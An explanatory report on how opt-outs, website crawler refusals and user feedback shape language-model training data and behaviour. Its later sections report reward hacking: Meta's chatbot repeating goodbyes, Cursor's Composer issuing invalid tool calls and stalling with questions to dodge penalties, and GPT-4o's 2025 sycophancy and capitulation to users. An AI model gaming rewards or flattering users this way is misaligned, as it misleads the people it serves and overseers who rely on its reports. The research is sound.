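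Premise 2 therefore holds for the proportions of different uses. Consumer use of Claude contains less work, less automation and more coursework than API use, and OpenAI expects a similar skew in its consumer data. The case that consumer data has large gaps in subject matter is weaker, because people bring coding, finance, legal and office tasks to individual accounts. Consumer data is more likely to lack certain situations, such as software that sends thousands of requests with nobody there to react, or a long project that depends on a firm's internal systems.

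### Who opts out

Opt-outs could widen or narrow these differences, but the companies' usage figures do not show which. The files OpenAI describes divide messages by plan, topic, country and whether they are work-related, but not by the user's training setting. OpenAI's Signals and Anthropic's Economic Index reports do not give opt-out rates. The invented example therefore uses illustrative rates rather than estimates.

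Researchers who study health records know this problem as consent bias. If a study can use only the records of patients who agree, its results may be wrong when those patients differ from the ones who refuse. The size of the error depends on how many people refuse and how different they are:

share among those who stay − share among everyone = opt-out rate × (share among those who stay − share among those who leave)

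In the example where users opt out 40% of professional conversations and 10% of other consumer conversations, 95 of the 500 leave, or 19%. Professional tasks make up 63% of the conversations that leave and 22% of those that stay, a difference of 41 points. Multiplying that difference by the 19% opt-out rate gives about 8 points, which is the fall in the professional share from 30% to 22%.

People who handle clients' confidential files have a reason to opt out more often than others. But people also confide in chatbots about their health and relationships, and may guard those conversations just as closely. If users opted out of training for 10% of professional conversations and 40% of other consumer conversations, the professional share of the conversations left for training would rise from 30% to 39%.

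The training setting usually covers a whole account rather than one task. An accountant who opts out to protect a client's ledger also withdraws conversations about recipes and holiday plans, so opting out is less closely tied to any particular kind of task, though it may be more closely tied to the kind of person who uses the account. If cautious people opt out more, the training data will contain fewer examples of how they use the model, perhaps including checking its answers and complaining about mistakes.

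A published opt-out rate would narrow the uncertainty even without data on who opts out. If opt-outs removed 5% of the consumer conversations in the example, and all of those were professional, the professional share would fall only from 30% to 26%. If opt-outs removed 30%, the professional share could fall to zero.

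## What website opt-outs remove from public text

Premise 2, that excluded data differ from what remains, also applies to public web text. The difference is easier to study there than in conversations because researchers can read pages from websites that opt out as well as pages from those that don't. They can also train one model with the opted-out pages and one without, then compare them.

Developers collect web text with crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and save copies. OpenAI's crawler for training data is GPTBot, and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2008.

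### Four ways to refuse

Most website owners who opt out do so in robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on their site that lists which pages each crawler should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. In June 2024, however, the press reported that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. A month later, 26 news sites that had given its crawler partial access blocked it completely. Owners who distrust a crawler can also set their servers to reject it, or plant decoy pages to catch it.

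European Union law can make the request binding. The 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use, for example by "machine-readable means". The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Courts have not settled when robots.txt counts as one. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes a Budapest ruling that accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. An Amsterdam court, however, found that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient.

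A website owner can use ordinary prose in the site's terms to prohibit AI training. But crawlers don't click "I agree", so the owner may struggle to show that the developer accepted the terms. The EU directive leaves room for terms to rule out commercial text mining. However, German law recognizes a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, and courts disagree about whether ordinary prose qualifies.

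A negotiated contract is the most binding option, because a named developer has agreed to specific conditions and the publisher can sue if the developer breaks them. It is the closest equivalent to a business customer's no-training clause. Publishers can also use such a contract to license their text to a developer.

How much text is off limits depends on which opt-outs a developer honors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit of C4, a widely used collection of web text, which found that robots.txt restricted 5% of the text. Counting terms of service raised the figure to 45%. Lawenda found opt-outs from text mining or AI training in the terms of fewer than 0.1% of sites in five European countries. These results are compatible because the audit measured text, much of which comes from large sites, while Lawenda counted sites. A study that filters only by robots.txt may therefore remove much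 less text than a developer who also obeys every site's terms.

### Who opts out

Lawenda's October 2026 survey covered 3,445,751 reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country domains. Only 45,837 of them (1.3%) opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Many site owners did not choose to opt out themselves. Defaults set by e-commerce platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak list, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its default settings add a line to robots.txt that allows search engines but not AI training. Without that line, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

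Between 60% and 95% of a platform's sites carried the opt-out when the platform turned it on by default, but at most 2.1% did when owners had to switch it on. Defaults may matter as much in Anthropic's pop-up for consumers, which preselected the option to allow training. On the web, defaults also affect which kinds of text are removed. For example, Shoptet's setting can remove thousands of shops' product descriptions from Czech training data without affecting newspapers.

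The survey probably undercounts opt-outs because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Slovak list.

Even so, the share of sites that opt out is a poor measure of how much text is lost, because sites with more visitors and more text opt out more often. An earlier audit, which Lawenda cites, found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to three training collections, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPTBot was refused by 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites worldwide and 10.6% of the top million. Refusals also varied by subject, from more than 14% of news and entertainment sites to 9% of education sites and 4% of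 shopping sites. These differences give web text its own selection skew, by site size and by subject.

### Training with and without the refused pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how this skew affects a model. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. They then dropped every page from sites whose robots.txt blocked at least one of about a dozen AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, and the share of personal blogs rose. The mix of topics and formats otherwise hardly changed.

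They call the resulting difference in performance the data compliance gap:

data compliance gap = score of a model trained on all the text − score of a model trained without the refused pages

Fan and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. The exact method trains both models from scratch and varies only the training text. They used it on models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each trained on 100 billion tokens. The second method, which takes less compute, starts with a model trained only on permitted text and adds some refused pages during the last stretch of training, when the developer makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. It approximates the gap and lets researchers test one subject at a time.

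In the from-scratch comparison, ten general benchmarks detected no general effect from obeying opt-outs. The model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8, and the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5. That small advantage depends on one benchmark, Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The compliant model scored 57.5 on it and the other model 52.2. Without Winogrande, the compliant model averages 41.1 and the other model 41.4.

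In more specific tests, however, the compliant model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that the refused science and medical pages contain many structured facts, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Their result on structured facts is the closest to the accountant's ledger, which is itself a table, but recalling a fact from a Wikipedia table is a different task from noticing that the March rent appears twice.

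The medical experiment used the cheaper method and restored pages from sites such as WebMD and Healthline. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, and the other test covers claims in public health and science.

| Total training | Test | Permitted text only | Medical pages restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| 100 billion tokens | Health and science claims | 41.5 | 42.1 |
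| 1.7 trillion tokens | PubMedQA | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |

The restored pages clearly helped only in the longer run. Restoring news, or mathematics and science, produced no consistent gain on the matching tests. The medical set contained about 10 billion tokens and the news set about 1 billion, so this doesn't show that medical pages are more useful than news pages.

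Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of far more newspapers opting out by removing 1,158 news publishers from the permitted text, which took out another 4% of the tokens. The average score on general benchmarks changed by no more than 0.2 points, and the model did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time.

### Copies and licenses

Removing a newspaper's website from a training collection doesn't remove copies of its articles on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched their collections for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page. These documents made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one. Some of the remaining matches were articles that bloggers had copied, including one about a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up with NASA. The filter also removed Medical Xpress, a science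 news site that reposts university press releases, but other sites still carried a Stanford release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome.

These copies help explain why losing so many news sites did so little harm. The model could still learn about an event from a blog, an encyclopedia or another outlet's report. The copies also limit what an owner can achieve with robots.txt, which applies only to the site that hosts it.

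Business data excluded by contract rarely has copies elsewhere on the public web. If a firm's contract keeps its ledger out of training, there is no public copy to train on instead, and the accountant's complaint about the rent appears only in the excluded conversation. The small effect of web opt-outs is therefore weak evidence that business exclusions also have a small effect.

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers can still license its text to one developer, which can then train on it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Opt-outs therefore remove different text for different developers, and an article that OpenAI can use may be off limits to a rival without a license.

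Text that owners withhold from GPTBot can also reach a model through chats. Some owners refuse GPTBot but admit ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it. Among the top million sites, 10.6% refused GPTBot and only 6.5% refused ChatGPT-User. If OpenAI trained on those conversations, its models could learn from text that the owners had tried to keep out of training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise this possibility but did not measure how often it happens.

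### The limits of small models

Fan's team tested how much its 1.5-billion-parameter models had learned from the *New York Times* by writing 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about events in the newspaper's articles. Guessing would score about 25%. The model trained on the articles scored 28.9% and the one trained without the refused pages scored 27.5%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, scored 89.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can retain only a limited amount of its training text. Because the small model learned little from newspaper articles even when trained on them, the comparison cannot show how much a large model would lose without them.

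The Apertus project in Switzerland applied the same kind of filter to much larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). The project applied opt-outs retroactively because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a page, but its archive still holds pages saved before the owner refused. A newspaper that first blocked crawlers in 2023 may therefore have ten years of articles in the archive.

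Hernández-Cano and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025.
3. They checked it for rules against a list of AI crawlers.
4. If a site refused any crawler on the list, they removed the refused content from all their web data from 2013 to 2024.

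Honoring website opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. This policy is stricter than ChatGPT's consumer opt-out, which covers only new conversations. The project still treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, and it did not apply opt-outs made after January 2025 to these models.

The filter also removed more than most developers would have to, because it dropped a document if the owner had refused even one crawler. Among the removed English documents in the project's breakdown, about 82% came from owners who refused GPTBot and 44% from owners who refused ClaudeBot. A developer that obeyed only the rules addressed to its own crawler could have kept many of the documents whose owners had not refused that crawler.

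The Apertus models matched or beat some comparable open models on multilingual tests, so the project built a capable model while obeying opt-outs. Judging how much the missing text hurt performance would require an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text, which the Apertus release does not include.

### Reputable and unreliable news

Opt-outs may leave the general mix of topics about the same while changing the quality of the sources within a topic. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using news outlet ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when the figures were 23% and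 4.6%.

Suppose 80 of every 100 news pages come from reputable sites and 20 from unreliable ones. If refusals removed 60% of the reputable pages and 9.1% of the unreliable ones, 32 reputable pages and about 18 unreliable ones would remain. The unreliable share would rise from 20% to about 36%. This is a worst case, since it treats a refusal of any one crawler as a refusal of all crawlers and ignores pages still available through copies or licenses.

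Robots.txt may also exaggerate the difference in crawlers' actual access to reputable and misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were less likely to have robots.txt rules against ClaudeBot, but when Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under its name, 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them, compared with 24.8% of reputable sites.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effect in FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose by 12% in relative terms. These changes match the pattern of refusals, but they do not claim that refusals caused them, and the web itself also changed over those years. The collection did not get worse on every measure, since the share of text that a classifier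 rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

### From sources to values

The evidence on news sites therefore supports premise 2 for a model's sources, but it does not show a change in the model's values. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined websites, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined websites and datasets, but neither team trained a model. Fan and colleagues trained models, but they tested knowledge and memorization. An experiment on values would also give the two models being compared the same post-training and test how they act when aims conflict.

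Political opinions offer some indirect evidence. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) studied three families of open models with public training data. The researchers classified the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 political statements. The stances in the data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For most models, the match was already strong before post-training.

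Ceron and colleagues stress that this correlation does not show what would happen if someone changed the data. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues. They also compared four pretraining datasets that different teams had filtered differently. All four leaned the same way on every issue, though more strongly on some issues than on others. This suggests that opt-outs removing another 8% of the text probably wouldn't change the direction either, although they might make a lean stronger or weaker.

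A larger change of sources can alter a model's leanings. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open model. The researchers trained one copy further on political text from Wikipedia and another on matching text from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. They then had the models debate simulated users. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to left-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to right-wing ones. This evidence is causal, but the researchers trained each copy on concentrated political text from one source, whereas opt-outs reduce the amount of text from many sources within trillions of tokens.

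Post-training may then hide any political lean that pretraining leaves. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model that had only been pretrained with its instruction-tuned version, using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The researchers found five features that responded to recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features were active on a few of the 84 test prompts in the pretrained model and on none in the instruction-tuned version. The researchers concluded that tuning had made the model appear neutral but left its partisan structure in place. If so, a lean that came from missing web pages could persist inside a model without showing in its ordinary answers.

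## How user feedback shapes a model's behavior

Premise 3 was that the kind of data the exclusions leave available for training shapes a model's behavior. User feedback could do this most directly, because a developer can turn people's reactions into a reward signal and train the model to increase it. Researchers often blame such training for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with, praises or validates a user too much.

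### From reactions to rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave hearts tended to come back. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. Retention is a natural goal for a consumer product, but an accounting firm would care more about whether the model checked a ledger correctly.

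The training had three steps:

1. The researchers labeled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about 0.1% of replies had one, so they built a set of a million examples in which hearted replies made up 10%.
2. They trained a small model to read up to ten turns of a conversation and estimate the probability that the latest reply would get a heart.
3. A larger Llama model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt. The researchers trained it on the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

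Developers rarely use feedback alone. With one primary signal, such as expert judgments of quality, and one feedback signal, the total is a weighted sum:

total reward = (primary weight × primary score) + (feedback weight × feedback score)

Suppose two replies to the accountant both point out the duplicate rent, but one adds flattery. The primary signal scores the plain reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.8, while the feedback signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. With a primary weight of 0.8 and a feedback weight of 0.2, the plain reply wins 0.82 to 0.80. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply wins 0.80 to 0.78.

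A small change in the weights can therefore reverse the ranking of two replies with similar scores, but it takes a much larger change to reward a serious error. If the flattering reply missed the duplicate rent and the primary signal scored it 0.2, the feedback weight would have to exceed 0.7 for that reply to rank first.

Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and varied only the weight on hearts. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding up three scores for every reply. They then tested the resulting models on Meta AI's users, with at least a million prompts for each model.

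| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. The word "bye" also became more common, because replies containing it were twice as likely as others to have a heart, which people often give at the end of a pleasant chat. The most heavily trained model began saying goodbye repeatedly for no reason. This is an example of reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

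This is strong evidence for premise 3, because the researchers changed only the weight on feedback and assigned users to the models at random. The evidence concerns a particular kind of feedback, hearts, which clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Meta did not test how the trained models handled office work.

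### When consumers outvote professionals

Contractual exclusions could affect a model's conduct by changing whose preferences count. Take an invented example in which consumers prefer the more agreeable of two answers 60% of the time and professionals prefer it 35% of the time. If p is the professional share of the feedback, the agreeable answer wins this share of comparisons:

(1 − p) × 60% + p × 35%

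When the professional share is 30%, as in the earlier example of a training pool, the agreeable answer wins 52.5% of the time. At 55%, the share found in all use, it wins 46.25% of the time. It wins more than half the time only when the professional share is below 40%.

Training can turn these narrow margins into large differences in behavior. Under the logistic formula for preferences, a 52.5% win rate gives the agreeable answer a score advantage of 0.10, and a 46.25% win rate gives it a disadvantage of 0.15. A standard form of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(score difference ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.05, it ends up giving the agreeable answer 88% of the time with the 52.5% win rate and 5% of the time with the 46.25% win rate.

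The 60% figure is close to what researchers at Meta found in public data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three sets of human judgments.

| Dataset | Judges | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
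|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, so agreeableness often gave judges no reason to prefer either answer. Much of the agreement was also justified, since judges in each dataset tended to favor the more agreeable answer when the user had made a valid factual claim, and a model should learn to agree with valid claims.

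The judges differed more when the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's judges preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment's judges preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. The two datasets also contain different conversations and instructions, so the judges may not account for the whole difference. Still, the contrast makes it plausible that changing who gives feedback would change what a model learns about correcting people.

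The 35% figure for professionals has no comparable support. The evidence is mixed on whether people want more candor when an answer has serious consequences. Between low and high stakes, the preference for agreeable answers shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 in HH-RLHF but grew from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. An accountant with a filing deadline might value a blunt correction, or might prefer to hear that everything is in order.

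The main objection to the example is that a model doesn't have to behave the same way with everyone. A reward model's input includes the conversation as well as the answer, so it can learn that users prefer candor when checking a client's books and agreeableness when sharing a poem. In that case, the 52.5% average is irrelevant. Raising the professional share from 30% to 55% would change little, as long as the pool already held enough professional examples for the model to learn from.

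This objection is a good one, but it holds only if the model can recognize the context. If someone pastes a table and asks "does this look right?", the prompt may not show whether the person is an accountant, and the majority's preference will then have more influence. A support gap causes a similar problem, because the model has to apply behavior learned in other situations to one that was absent from its training data. The pool may also include the relevant task but with ratings from people who lack the expertise to judge it, such as salespeople rating ledger checks.

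Meta's experiment shows how a habit can spread beyond the situations where it fits. The model that predicted heart reactions could see the earlier conversation, so it could have learned that goodbyes belong at the end. But the chatbot trained on its scores still said goodbye to people who had just greeted it or typed gibberish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

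The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

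A new signal can weaken an old one's influence even if the developer doesn't change the old one's weight. In the ledger example, raising the feedback weight from 0.2 to 0.3 while keeping the primary weight at 0.8 gives the flattering reply the higher score, 0.88 to 0.87.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, had emphasized feedback, saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The fuller account makes it harder to blame the thumbs ratings alone. OpenAI also reported that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

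Later experiments make it plausible that memory plays a role. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message that invited undeserved agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile had this effect without any further training.

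OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs ratings and by which answers people preferred. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. A trial with accountants might have caught the problem if they had checked the answers against their ledgers rather than only saying whether they liked them.

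The incident therefore gives premise 3 some support, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal, or break the ratings down by plan. In response, OpenAI went back to the earlier model, planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and added sycophancy to the tests a model must pass before release. None of these steps depended on business data.

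### Cursor's real-time reinforcement learning

A developer can also reward a model based on what people do with its answers rather than whether they like them. Cursor trains its Composer model this way, using a process it calls real-time reinforcement learning. The training caused slightly more edits to stay in users' code.

Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens of interactions.
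2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and produces a new version.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

The speed matters because the rewards then describe the behavior of nearly the same model that Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues explain that training on older data is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Cursor also prefers real users to simulated ones because it can simulate a computer accurately, but not the person giving the instructions.

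Composer learned two ways to game the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If a finished task earned +1 and a failed one −1, and Composer had a 20% chance of finishing a hard task, trying would earn −0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8), while an invalid call would earn 0. Training made Composer issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures.

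The second was the habit, described earlier, of putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done will not put up with them for long. That is plausible for broken commands and missing edits, but less so for flattery, which many users enjoy, as OpenAI's trial showed.

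Cursor's privacy settings determine which users' work supplies the rewards. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions when a user turns off Privacy Mode, and does not train on customer data when it is on. Team members have Privacy Mode on by default, and administrators can stop them from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Individuals can turn it on too. According to an older version of Cursor's *Security* page, more than 50% of all users had Privacy Mode on.

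Real-time training therefore uses data from individuals who have Privacy Mode off and from teams that have chosen to turn it off, but not from companies that keep the default setting. A team's choice can add many people at once because, according to the current version of Cursor's *Security* page, new members inherit the team's setting.

This selection skew differs from the one in the agreeable-answer example. The remaining users still write software, and a freelancer has much the same reason as a bank's programmer to delete code that doesn't work. The exclusions could matter more for habits that depend on the employer, such as how cautiously to change an old payment system. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would presumably require those organizations to allow training on their data.

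### Sycophancy without user ratings

If consumers' ratings were the main source of sycophancy, models trained without them should show little of it. With open models, researchers can check this by testing checkpoints, which are versions saved at successive stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, including base models, which have only been through pretraining.

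The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure separately how firmly a model held its answer and how far a user's claim moved it. They defined the model's lead as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to the probability of the answer the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion shrinks that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

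For example, a base model that gives the right answer 60% probability and the wrong one 20% has a lead of log(3), or about 1.1. A post-trained model that gives them 98% and 1% has a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 2 would change the first model's answer but not the second's, so counting only changed answers would make the second model look less open to influence.

With this method, Yao and colleagues found two behaviors with different origins. The first is deferring to a claim that accompanies the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept that ranking.

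The second behavior is capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer and then drops it when the user objects. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no reason or alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always did so when they had been most certain. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain, and still dropped between 6% and 52% where they had been most certain.

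Capitulation is closer to the concern about professional work, where an accountant might wrongly insist that a correct entry is a mistake. But the tests were narrower than that, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one follow-up message and single-letter answers, with no reasoning before the models answered.

User ratings are only one possible reason why post-training makes models more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer when challenged on factual questions it had answered correctly. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference learning.

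Only 11 examples in the preference data, or 0.004%, had a user correcting a fact, and none of the preferred answers capitulated by wrongly accepting the correction. For nearly half of the pairs, the developers had taken the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, without asking anyone which was better. The large model happened to capitulate 22.5 times as often as the small one.

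Blank and colleagues tested whether this difference was the cause by swapping the labels. Training on the original pairs of this kind produced a capitulation rate of 35%. When they treated the small model's answers as the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%. They then trained 15 more models with answers from different pairs of models and found that one quantity predicted much of the result:

log(capitulation rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers ÷ rate of the model that wrote the rejected answers)

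This quantity accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' capitulation. The signal was spread so thinly across the data that removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. A developer could therefore exclude every consumer conversation and still pass on sycophancy through its choice of models to write the training data.

The two studies disagree about when capitulation appears in training, probably because that depends on each developer's recipe. Yao and colleagues found that Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama, capitulated most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference learning. Blank and colleagues also measured a slight fall at the preference-learning stage, but capitulation more than doubled when they replaced the preference answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models.

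The training data published with *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) also shows what consumer logs can contribute. One of the preference datasets takes prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations released with *WildChat: 1M ChatGPT Interaction Logs in the Wild* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Language models wrote the competing answers, and a GPT model judged them. Consumers thus influenced the prompts Tülu 3 was trained on, but their ratings did not determine which answers it learned to prefer.

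The other checkpoints are harder to interpret. Lambert and colleagues note that the makers of most successful models disclose little about their post-training data. Llama, Qwen or Mistral models may have learned from consumer conversations or ratings, and Yao and colleagues could not determine which part of any model's training caused the capitulation.

An automated judge can encourage sycophancy even when its instructions are well meant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections" even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model under rules that emphasized each of 20 values, and again under rules that emphasized the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the rules that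 emphasized the values and 36.9% under the opposite rules.

The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce one. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment is another reason not to assume that a sycophantic answer in an office comes from consumer feedback. If a grading rule or the model that wrote the examples caused the sycophancy, adding business conversations to the pool may not remove it.

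### Training for warmth

A consumer product might also become less candid because its developer wants it to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same, then fine-tuned five models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

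The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest model did about as well as before, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the change.

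Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and neutral. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the damage probably did not come from fine-tuning itself or from the users' questions.

The experiment does not show whether a model could be warm in private chats and blunt at work. The researchers used equal numbers of several kinds of request, including technical and factual ones, and made the replies to all of them warmer. The models therefore had no examples of changing tone to suit the setting. A developer could supply such examples. The researchers suggest training on replies that are both warm and honest, such as those of skilled therapists.

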